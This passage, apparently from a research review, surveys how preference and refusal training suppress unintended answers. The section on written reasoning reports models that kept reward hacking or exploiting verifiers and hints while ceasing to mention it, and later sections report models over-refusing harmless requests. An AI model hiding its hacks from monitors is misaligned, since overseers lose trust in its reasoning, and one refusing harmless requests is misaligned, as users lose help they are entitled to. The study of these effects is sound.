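Several research groups noticed in 2024 that preferred answers often became less likely during such training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement and looked for its cause. Earlier explanations had blamed long answers, large collections of conflicting examples or models too small to learn everything at once. Razin and colleagues removed the first two by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained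 each model to give the preferred answer, then applied DPO, and repeated this with ten different prompts.

| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred answer | Other answers that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
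| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" in other spellings |

(The figures give the largest fall during training, averaged over the ten prompts. In the first three rows, variant spellings of the preferred answer rose too.)

The fall in the last row is the largest but the least harmful, because a model that writes "yes" instead of "Yes" still agrees. Razin and colleagues call such cases benign, and call a case catastrophic when the probability moves to answers with a substantially different meaning, as in the other three rows.

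Training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" can make it more likely to say "Yes", as we can show by adapting the features from the first example. Let "Never" have the features (1, 0, 0), "No" (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "Yes" (−0.6, 0.8, 0), again with equal probabilities at the start. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the weights along the difference between them, which is (−0.2, 0.6, 0). One step of size 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 0.20, raises "No" by 0.20 and raises "Yes" by 0.60. The probability of "No" still falls, from 0.33 to 0.32. After three equal steps it is 0.22, while that of "Yes" is 0.72.

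The training has done what the developer asked, because "No" is now more than three times as likely as "Never". But the two words share most of their features, so the training can separate them only by the few they don't share, and "Yes" has more of those than "No" does. If the rejected word had been less like "No", the training step would have relied more on the features that make "No" distinctive.

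### Refusals that became less likely

Razin and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which the preferred answer was a refusal. On the SORRY-Bench test set, its refusal rate for unsafe requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to compliant answers. This is the opposite of over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

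For longer answers, the theory predicts that a pair does the most damage when the model represents its two answers similarly. Razin and colleagues measure this similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent the text so far. If H⁺ is the sum of these embeddings over the preferred answer and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one, the score is H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺. The score rises as the two answers overlap more.

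In two widely used datasets, the score identified the training pairs that contributed most to the displacement. Measures based on shared words and other measures based on hidden embeddings did not. When the researchers removed the high-scoring pairs, the training no longer reduced refusals. This is good evidence about the cause, because the remaining pairs went through the same procedure. However, the theory simplifies by treating the hidden embeddings as numbers that training can set freely, whereas in a real model they all depend on the same weights.

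*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews the proposed explanations for displacement and finds that several groups have attributed it to pairs of similar answers, though each measured similarity differently. It also cites reports that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Displacement is riskier there than in conversation, because a model that becomes less likely to give one polite reply can give another, while a mathematics problem has few correct answers.

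### When one pair affects another

Penalties can also interfere across a whole dataset. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) first trained a model for one step on one pair of answers. The preferred answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and most others hardly changed. But an answer similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the data. Encouragement, like penalties, can therefore spill over to other answers.

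Kim and colleagues then took one training step on many pairs at once, and many of the preferred answers became less likely. According to their theory, an answer should become more likely if it wins its comparisons more often than the current model predicts. An answer that appears once and wins has a winning rate of 100%, which is always higher than the model's prediction, so every such answer should become more likely if the pairs don't affect one another. They attribute the drops partly to similarity in meaning. For example, a polite apology might win in one pair while a similar apology loses to a more helpful answer in another, and the penalty in the second pair would also make the first apology less likely.

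### The below-average answer in reinforcement learning

Developers train models to solve mathematics problems mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares the results. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

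Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73. A wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right therefore receives three times the penalty of a wrong answer to one it usually gets wrong. Every token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty, even in steps that were correct.

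Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested whether these penalties make correct answers less likely. They used three models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, and problems from the standard MATH collection and the American AIME competition. They collected eight answers to each question and kept the question only if some were right and some wrong. For each question they kept, they trained the model for one step, measured how much the probability of the correct answers had changed, and reset the model before the next question.

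The probability of the correct answers rose very little on some questions and fell on others. When Deng and colleagues repeated the step without the penalties, it generally rose much more, on many questions several times as much. They reset the model each time, which rules out interference from other questions, so the penalties on wrong answers to the same question must have held down the probability of the correct ones.

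One of their examples shows why penalizing a wrong answer can also make correct answers less likely. The question asks how many positive numbers less than 30 are both prime and odd. A correct answer lists the primes and the odd numbers, finds nine in common and reports 9. A wrong answer lists the primes correctly but ends its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and reports 8. Nearly everything in the wrong answer also belongs in a correct one. The tokens whose penalty most harmed the correct answers included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which describe the right method.

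Another answer marked wrong had the correct result in the wrong format. The penalty was meant to discourage the formatting error, but it applied to the whole answer and so made the correct reasoning less likely.

Deng and colleagues' remedy is to work out which tokens in a wrong answer most resemble the reasoning in the correct ones, and to reduce the penalty on those. In the single-step tests, this raised the correct answers more on every question than ordinary GRPO did. Sparing the same number of random tokens helped only modestly, so the choice of tokens mattered. They then trained four models fully and averaged the scores on five mathematics tests:

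| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Selective penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

These gains are weaker evidence than the single-step results. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points to the score on that test and 0.7 to the five-test average. That accounts for most of the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The largest model gained on AIME and another small test but lost three points on a set of olympiad problems. Still, all four averages moved in the same direction.

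Removing the penalties altogether did not help. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on its correct answers, it averaged 39.8, 1.3 points less than with ordinary GRPO. Half of that difference again comes from one AIME problem, but the result is no reason to give up penalties. On some questions, the likelihood of the correct answers rose more with penalties than without them, perhaps because squeezing favours a correct answer that is already the most likely.

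### Attempts to protect the good answers

Many proposed remedies change the training objective instead of the data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) changed the DPO loss slightly and reported less displacement and better results in conversation tests. *SLIME* (2026) notes that rejected answers are often fluent and partly correct, so sharply lowering their probability can also suppress valid grammar or reasoning. It adds one term that rewards the preferred answer directly, regardless of the gap between the two answers, and another that stops any token in the rejected answer from becoming extremely unlikely.

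The second term may matter more than it seems. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traced displacement token by token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that much of it came from a few outlier tokens whose probability had dropped steeply. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one very unlikely token makes the whole answer unlikely. The paper's remedy reduces these outliers, and with it the preferred answers stayed about as likely throughout DPO training as they were at the start.

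Models that describe pictures have the same problem. If the preferred caption is "a dog on a red sofa" and the rejected one is "a dog on a blue sofa", penalising the second also penalises "dog" and "sofa". Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACPO* that the model then relies less on the picture and more on what captions usually contain, so it describes things that aren't in the picture.

Their remedy weakens the penalty once the two answers are far enough apart. Each answer has a reward, which is β times the change in its log probability. The penalty on the rejected answer is multiplied by

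(reward of the preferred answer − target gap) / reward of the rejected answer

and kept between 0 and 1. Suppose the target gap is 3, the preferred answer's reward is −1 and the rejected answer's is −5. The multiplier is −4/−5, or 0.8. If the rejected answer falls to −10, the multiplier drops to 0.4. Ordinary DPO also weakens as the gap grows, but it weakens the encouragement and the penalty equally, whereas this method reduces only the penalty.

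Huang and colleagues trained two InternVL3 models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on about 320,000 pairs. The preferred answers stopped losing probability, and the models generally did better on tests for invented details than when trained with rival methods. The improvement fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a gentler penalty could improve a model in other ways.

Razin and colleagues found that filtering out similar pairs protected refusals better than adding a direct reward for the preferred answer. Deng and colleagues object that filtering wastes data and does nothing for correct answers whose probability rises too little. *ECHO* argues that methods that control probabilities leave unchanged the shared direction in the model's internal representations that causes the problem.

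These methods are also weak because they mostly protect the answer the developer has named as preferred. In the three-answer example, A' was neither preferred nor rejected, so a term that kept C's probability up would not have protected A'. Researchers could check for such losses by choosing some good answers beforehand, keeping them out of training and tracking their probability.

### From the answer to the written reasoning

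Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought to look for misbehaviour. In 2025 OpenAI showed that penalising bad behaviour in the reasoning can teach a model to continue the behaviour without writing about it. OpenAI therefore proposed penalising only the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) found that penalties on the output can still change the reasoning.

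In one experiment, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. For a smaller example, (x − 1)²(x + 2), the expanded derivative is 3x² − 3, which factors into 3(x − 1)(x + 1). The product rule instead gives 2(x − 1)(x + 2) + (x − 1)², and one can take out the factor x − 1 without ever writing 3x² − 3. Before training, the model did not use the product rule, even when the prompt included worked examples of it. The researchers penalised the expanded derivative only when it appeared in the output, but it also disappeared from the reasoning, where it was a useful step.

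This is collateral suppression without concealment, because the model had actually stopped writing the expanded form. The suppression did little harm to performance, since the model still factored the derivatives. Performance might have dropped more on a task with only one workable method.

The other two experiments did involve concealment. In one, Qwen3-8B had to submit an answer that it could find reliably only by reading the program that checked it. In separate runs, the researchers penalised either the word "verifier" in the output or any mention of reading the checking program. The model still submitted the correct answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned the program less often. In the last experiment, the correct answers were random and a hint in the prompt revealed them, for example by saying what a professor had answered. After being penalised for mentioning the hint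 in its output, Qwen3-4B still took its answers from the hint but mentioned it much less in its reasoning.

Drori and colleagues identify two causes. The first, as in the three-answer example, is that the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a change that makes a word rarer in one can make it rarer in the other. The second would operate even if the weights were separate. A model that writes "the verifier contains the answer" in its reasoning is more likely to write "verifier" in its output and be penalised. Reasoning without the word tends to lead to outputs without it, which earn more reward, so training reinforces it.

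The researchers addressed the first cause, shared weights, by using one model for the reasoning and another for the output. They addressed the second by changing the training step so that the penalty on the output no longer affected which reasoning the training reinforced. With both remedies, the reasoning in the checking-program experiment mentioned the program as often as it had without a penalty, and the model still earned a high reward. In the polynomial experiment, most of the expanded derivatives returned.

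With the hints, both remedies together preserved the mentions but reduced the training reward almost to zero. Either remedy alone also preserved the mentions and reduced the reward less. Developers would probably not accept a model that reasons openly but can't do the task, so the remedies are promising only for some kinds of training.

### A penalty on the reasoning itself

Google reported a more direct case in October 2026, in which a penalty applied to a model's written reasoning. Google tracked reward hacks, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

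During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Developers want to reduce hacking, not the writing about it. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the training by the words used in the reasoning would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

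We can't tell from these figures whether the penalty caused the rise in hacking. Models often find more shortcuts as training continues, and the penalty may have failed to prevent this. There is stronger evidence that the penalty reduced mentions of hacking. In a comparable run, Google shielded the reasoning from the penalty, and hacking-related language stayed roughly constant.

That comparison seems to conflict with the results of Drori and colleagues, who found that reasoning changed even when the penalty applied only to the output. This is possibly because they penalized wording in the output, such as the word "verifier", that was also common in the reasoning. Hacked solutions may share less wording with the reasoning behind them. It would help to repeat Google's comparison with a penalty on particular words in the output, and to train long enough to detect a slow change in the reasoning.

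## Which harmless requests and beliefs refusal training suppresses

Refusal training resembles punishment less closely than the penalties described so far, because it mostly rewards a refusal instead of penalising an answer. Developers give a model harmful requests paired with refusals and raise the probability of those refusals. Helpful answers become less likely only because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1.

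Training a model to refuse harmful requests may also make it refuse harmless ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that declined to explain how to blow up a balloon after training on refusals of requests such as how to blow up a house. The developers wanted to stop the model from helping with harmful requests, so the loss of its help with balloons is collateral suppression.

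### One request taken apart

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal to the harmful requests used in training, because much of their wording is harmless. One of their examples asks how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents:

| Part of the request | Harmful or harmless |
|---|---|
| Asking for the steps | harmless |
| Breaking into a locked cabinet | harmful |
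| A filing cabinet, documents and an office | harmless |
| Stealing sensitive documents | harmful |

If every training request that mentions a filing cabinet is about theft and is followed by a refusal, the model can learn to refuse because of the cabinet as easily as because of the theft. The cabinet is then in the same position as Roberts's tumbler. Xue and colleagues call harmless cues that come to produce refusals "refusal triggers".

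To find them, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, list the harmless events in each harmful request and rewrite the request to remove everything harmful with as few changes as possible. The example became a question about getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally and securely. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it. GPT-4o also paraphrased each one three times, moving further from the original each time. The third paraphrase of the example no longer mentioned a cabinet.

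Xue and colleagues then trained a version of Llama-3-8B that had previously refused very little, and measured how often it refused these harmless requests:

| Request | Before training | Trained only on refusals | Trained on refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten request | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| First paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Second paraphrase | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
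| Third paraphrase | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

After training only on refusals, the model refused almost everything. When the training also included harmless examples, it refused less often as requests grew less like the harmful ones. Similarly, Honig's pigeons showed a gradient only after training with an unpunished comparison. Llama 2, an older model, fits this pattern less well, because its refusal rate fell from 95% to 62% across the same four kinds of request even without harmless examples. However, before training it had also refused the rewritten requests more often than the third paraphrases.

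Refusal can spread even to requests that do not look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, during refusal training and reports that its probability of refusing a normal request reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. Developers would want neither these refusals nor a refusal to explain how to open one's own filing cabinet.

### Harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones

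Developers often try to prevent over-refusal by mixing ordinary requests and helpful answers into the training. Xue and colleagues did this with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. In a separate run they used only 248 harmless examples, which they had made from the refusal triggers. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
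|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmless lookalikes refused (OR-Bench-Hard) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems has stopped helping with harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The matched examples prevented nearly all of the harmless refusals but made the model somewhat less safe. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the original level, but most of their figures are still above it.

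The two sets of examples also differed in size, so this comparison can't show that likeness to the harmful requests made the difference. Another experiment gives better evidence that it did. When the researchers built the harmless examples from the second or third paraphrases, which were less like the harmful requests, the model refused 55% or 60% of everyday requests instead of 21%. It also failed to refuse about 4% of harmful requests instead of 8%.

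The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which scored the model's own answers by whether they were harmful. This is closer to punishment, and the suppression was narrower. Even with Alpaca as the harmless data, the model refused none of the maths problems and only 7% of everyday requests, though it still refused 98% of the lookalikes. The suppression may instead have been narrower because this method also keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Matched examples reduced refusals of lookalikes to 57%, but the model then failed to refuse 25% of harmful requests, up from 8%.

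All these figures depend on searching the answers for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a polite evasion without such a phrase would count as help.

Kim and Kim changed the refusals instead of the harmless examples. A typical refusal is a stock apology followed by a reason. They trained four models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, keeping both parts of the refusal or only one. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in the XSTest test when trained on both parts, and 71% when trained on the reasons alone. Training on the reasons alone left its compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one safety test but raised it from 2% to 6% on another.

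The apology in a refusal is the same whatever the user asked, so a model can learn to produce it from any cue that harmful requests have in common. A reason such as "counterfeiting money is illegal" depends more on the particular request. That would explain why reasons that named the forbidden act raised the share of harmless lookalikes answered to 80%, compared with 66% for vague reasons.

### Why correct examples may not be enough

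A model can go on refusing harmless lookalikes even when its training pairs them with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, suggest that the harmful examples pull the lookalikes towards refusal. They define a model's preference for refusing a given request as

preference = log probability of a refusal − log probability of a helpful answer

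A small training step on harmful requests changes this preference by approximately

step size × (overlap with learning to refuse the lookalike − overlap with learning to answer it)

Overlap here measures how much two training steps change the model's weights in the same direction. Suppose the overlaps are 0.6 and 0.2 and the step size is 0.1. Each step then raises the preference for refusal by 0.04. If the overlaps stayed the same, 50 steps would raise it by 2, multiplying the odds of refusal over the helpful answer by about seven. Training examples that pair the lookalike with its correct answer would have to offset that increase.

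Chen and colleagues found the same imbalance in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The training steps for different harmful requests were very similar, so their effects added up. They also plotted how the model represented the requests at each of its 32 layers. Harmful requests and lookalikes were visibly separate at layer 13 but overlapped more in later layers. The plots are weaker evidence because a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in a layer.

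Their remedy changes how the model learns from the lookalikes. It removes the part of each such training step that lies along the main directions of the harmful steps, and adds a term that pushes the two kinds of request apart inside the model. They trained on 500 examples: 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 lookalikes. The table gives the share of harmless lookalikes that each model answered:

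| Model and test | Before | Ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, OR-Bench-Hard | 26% | 66% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B, OKTest | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Llama-2-13B, OR-Bench-Hard | 20% | 59% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B, OKTest | 72% | 94% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B, OR-Bench-Hard | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Gemma-7B, OKTest | 64% | 75% | 87% |

Ordinary training also included lookalikes with helpful answers, and it produced most of the improvement in the two Llama models. Gemma did slightly worse on OR-Bench-Hard until the researchers added their remedy. Some of the training lookalikes came from OR-Bench-Hard, though not the ones used in the test. None came from OKTest, so the OKTest results are better evidence that the effect extends to new kinds of request.

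The remedy did little harm to safety or general ability. Safety scores on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, stayed the same or rose. On another safety collection, Llama-2-7B fell from 99.8% to 98.6%, and no model lost more than 0.7 percentage points on any test of general ability. However, the remedy leaves the training steps on harmful requests unchanged, so its success doesn't prove that those steps cause over-refusal.

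The lookalike requests in these tests are harmless by design, so refusing them is collateral suppression. A cautious developer might accept refusing some borderline ones, but would be less likely to accept refusing a question about taking a good photograph because it uses the word "shoot".

### Harmless requests framed like attacks

People who want a harmful answer often hide the request in a role-play or a hypothetical story. A novelist may use the same framing for a harmless scene. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured how training a model against these attacks affects its responses to such harmless requests.

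They gave two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, 5,000 harmful requests framed this way and collected 64 responses to each request. They kept the requests that sometimes but not always produced harmful responses, which left 2,388 for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller. In one run, they trained each model on the half of its requests that had most often produced harmful responses, paired with its own safe responses. In another, they alternated these with an equal number of harmless requests in the same framing, paired with helpful answers.

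| Model and measure | Before | Attacks only | Attacks and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: attacks that succeeded | 11.5% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 8B: harmless requests framed like attacks, refused | 22.4% | 83.8% | 49.0% |
| 8B: plain harmless requests refused | 4.5% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| 3B: attacks that succeeded | 20.1% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 3B: harmless requests framed like attacks, refused | 14.3% | 90.0% | 66.2% |
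| 3B: plain harmless requests refused | 5.1% | 55.1% | 19.0% |

(The attacks and the harmless requests framed like them come from one test collection, WildJailbreak, and the plain requests from another.)

Training on the attacks, rather than further training in general, caused most of the increase in refusals. When the researchers trained control models on the same number of plain harmless requests, refusals of the attack-like requests rose by at most 10 percentage points, compared with about 60 or more after training on the hardest attacks.

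The larger model refused 49% of the harmless requests framed like attacks when Gupta and colleagues mixed harmless examples with the most successful attacks, and 30% when they used a random half of the attacks instead. But with the random half, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 7.9%. Across both models and both ways of choosing the attacks, adding the harmless examples raised the attack success rate by between 2 and 6 percentage points.

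Developers may intend part of this suppression. Attackers favour elaborate role-play, so a developer may want the model to handle it cautiously, even if that means refusing some harmless fiction. This can't justify the refusals of plain requests, which had no suspicious framing.

### Refusals in released models

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models that anyone can download and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of borderline but harmless requests. A model's refusal rate on these requests had almost no correlation with how often it produced harmful content (r = −0.03). Airavata, which refused the most, still produced harmful content in response to 11.7% of harmful requests, while Qwen-2.5-7B had rates below 1% for both. The models differ in too many ways to show which training caused these differences, but Qwen's results suggest that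 a model can be safe without refusing many harmless requests.

Some models refused harmless prompts about particular groups of people. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and the related Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish. Refusing such a harmless statement treats the person's identity as the problem. One plausible cause is that words for such groups often occur in hateful training requests, though the audit did not test this.

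Most of the training experiments used small models that are now old. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal rates for its newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in areas such as user wellbeing and bias. But in its tests of coding requests related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also over-refused more.

Companies also block requests with classifiers, separate programs that check requests or answers. The resulting loss of harmless uses is partly intended. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity and accepted that its classifiers would block some benign uses. By contrast, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could also be used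 to cause harm. A virologist with a legitimate question loses help because the company accepted that loss, not because refusal training suppressed more than intended.

### Minds, animals and spirits

Refusal training may also change answers to questions no one would think to refuse. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), Kim, Street and colleagues switched off learned refusal in three small models, one Llama and two Gemma, and asked them which things have minds. They later repeated and extended the study in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026).

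The questions asked, for example, to what extent a cheetah experiences emotions or the ocean has consciousness, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the later study, the average ratings were as follows, alongside those of 500 Americans:

| Subject of the questions | Refusal on | Refusal off | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
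| Technology, such as cars | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Nature, such as mountains and wind | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | not asked |

Every rise was statistically significant except the one for humans. With refusal on, the models' ratings of chatbots, technology and nature were close to the human averages, and switching refusal off raised them well above those averages. Only the ratings of animals started far below the human average and moved towards it.

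The models differed greatly, which the averages don't show. With refusal on, Llama rated animals at 6.23, almost equal to the human average, while the two Gemma models rated them at about 3. So most of the evidence that refusal training makes models underrate animal minds comes from Gemma.

The models also endorsed the supernatural more with refusal off. On 13 questions about whether things like ghosts, witches and karma exist, their average rose from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3. Belief in God rose only from 4.58 to 4.81 on a six-point scale. The earlier study had found that it rose by 2.9 points out of 10 when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but by 0.4 when they answered directly. The smaller Gemma model moved by 6 points when it reasoned first and not at all when it answered directly, so the result for God depends heavily on how the researchers asked.

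Reasoning about other people's thoughts did not measurably change. One test describes a man who notices that a shy colleague's manager keeps speaking for her in meetings, and asks whether he wanted to help her. The changes in accuracy after switching refusal off, in percentage points, were:

| Test | Earlier study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of others (MoToMQA) | +2.4 | −1.4 |
| Thoughts of others (HI-ToM) | −4.2 | +0.2 |
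| Thoughts of others (SimpleToM) | +0.8 | not used |
| Facts in the same stories (MoToMQA) | +3.8 | +1.4 |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | +2.1 | 0.0 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. But the first test has only 70 questions, and the earlier study's margin of error was about 7 points either way, so a modest loss or gain could have gone unnoticed.

Whether the suppressed answers were harmless depends on the subject. Developers intend to discourage models from claiming to be conscious, because such claims can reinforce a vulnerable user's delusions, and they may welcome lower ratings for chatbots in general. A low rating for a television's emotions is sensible. But there is good evidence that many animals have minds, and a model that underrates animals' minds could give worse advice about their treatment. Spiritual belief is harder to judge. Doubting vampires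 does no harm, but a model that leans against religious belief may be less useful to a believer who wants to discuss their faith.

### What switching refusal off can show

Switching off the refusal mechanism in a trained model is a different test from comparing the model before and after training. Training adjusts the whole model, and other parts may come to depend on the refusal mechanism, so switching it off does not restore the model as it was before training.

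Switching refusal off might also have made the models more agreeable, and so more willing to rate anything highly. The unchanged test scores are some evidence against this, because a model that agreed with every statement would do badly on the false ones. Asking the models to rate physical properties, such as a robot's durability, would have been a more direct check, but the researchers used such questions only to study the models' internal representations, not to compare ratings.

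The researchers did compare one model, Llama, before and after training, but they lacked the earlier versions of the Gemma models. Training made Llama's internal representation of attributing minds more opposed to its representation of refusing, but hardly changed how its representation of reasoning about others' thoughts related to refusing. This supports the idea that training linked attributing minds to refusing. However, the training also taught Llama to follow instructions in general, and the researchers did not compare its ratings before and after training.

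Kim, Street and colleagues argue that training against malicious use unintentionally suppressed mind attribution. Nearly 98% of the harmful requests they used to identify the refusal mechanism had nothing to do with whether an AI has a mind. But the researchers used their own examples rather than the developers' training data. If Meta and Google also trained their models to deny having feelings, that training might have lowered the ratings for chatbots, and the effect might then have spread to animals.

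A second intervention in the later study made the models more likely to claim consciousness, and it raised the ratings about twice as much as switching refusal off did. Answers to 95 survey questions on subjects such as religion and hope moved closer to people's answers overall, but the rating for technology reached 6.82, against a human average of 1.86. The result shows that changing a model's claims about its own mind can affect its answers about cows and mountains, but not that refusal training worked this way. A clearer test would be to train two copies of the same untuned model, one with refusal examples and one without, and ask both about animals.

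## How far the clinical cases inform model training

The filing cabinet in the refusal data resembles Roberts's tumbler, but it is unclear whether such similarities let anyone predict a model's behaviour from what happened to patients. No study seems to have tested the comparison directly by giving a language model and an animal or person the same learning problem.

### Three positions

One position is that the clinical cases apply to model training, because a penalty applies to a whole act or answer, and any learner has to divide the blame among the features that occurred together. The mathematics partly supports this. If the learner's error is half the squared difference between outcome and expectation, ½(λ − ΣV)², its slope with respect to the strength of any cue present is −(λ − ΣV). A small step down that slope changes the cue's strength in proportion to λ − ΣV, which is the Rescorla-Wagner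 rule. Developers also train models by moving weights down the slope of an error measure. But a model has many layers, and training changes the features themselves as well as their strengths.

Nicholas Andresen's *The Hidden Cost of Our Lies to AI* (2025) comes closest to defending this position. He compares training on human feedback to punishing a dog for growling, which may stop the growling but leave the dog aggressive and liable to bite without warning. Breeding calm dogs over many generations instead changes their temperament. Andresen worries that a model penalised for emotional language may learn only where such language is penalised. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning fits his warning, since the model wrote less about hacking without hacking less. But the comparison assumes that something like the dog's aggression persists out of sight, and a model that writes fewer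 emotional sentences may not have any emotion left.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy doubts that biology is a good guide to models. He said that brains "came from a very different process" and that he was very hesitant to take inspiration from them (quoted in Willison, 2025). Karpathy was not discussing aversion therapy, but there are reasons to apply his doubt to it. Models have no established counterpart to fear or nausea. Developers change a model's weights directly, whereas a therapist could only arrange events and hope they had the intended effect. Developers can also choose the training data freely, add thousands of harmless examples, and go back to an earlier copy if the result is bad.

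Models' lack of fear and nausea is a good reason not to expect them to lose behaviour as frightened animals do. Rats that had received inescapable shock ate less and slept badly, and nothing in a model obviously corresponds to that. Developers' direct access to the weights is a weaker reason. They choose examples and a loss, not the finished weights, and many sets of weights fit the same examples, including some that make a model refuse because of the filing cabinet. Being able to choose the data freely makes collateral suppression easier to cure, but the problem may still arise.

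The most cautious position is that the clinical cases are only a source of hypotheses, and that only experiments on models count as evidence. This position has no obvious advocate for these particular cases, and it needs the least justification. But it gives a developer no reason to expect one result over another before the experiment, and a pattern that has held in pigeons, rats and people probably deserves somewhat more trust than an arbitrary guess.

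### Does one kind of example have a narrow effect?

The Belfast patients, whom doctors made sick with whisky, went on drinking other alcohol. Training a model on one kind of example often has a much broader effect. Models trained only to write insecure code have gone on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where narrow training on bad behaviour leads to worse behaviour on unrelated subjects.

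Training on harmless examples can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned. Training on a matching set of popular tastes did not have this effect.

Those models acquired a behaviour instead of losing one, but suppression can spread widely too. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, wanted to stop Google's Gemma model from writing as if it were distressed. Preference training on only 280 pairs cut its highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%, and the improvement held across question types, user tones and conversation lengths. This is weaker evidence than the insecure code result, because a small set of examples can still include several kinds.

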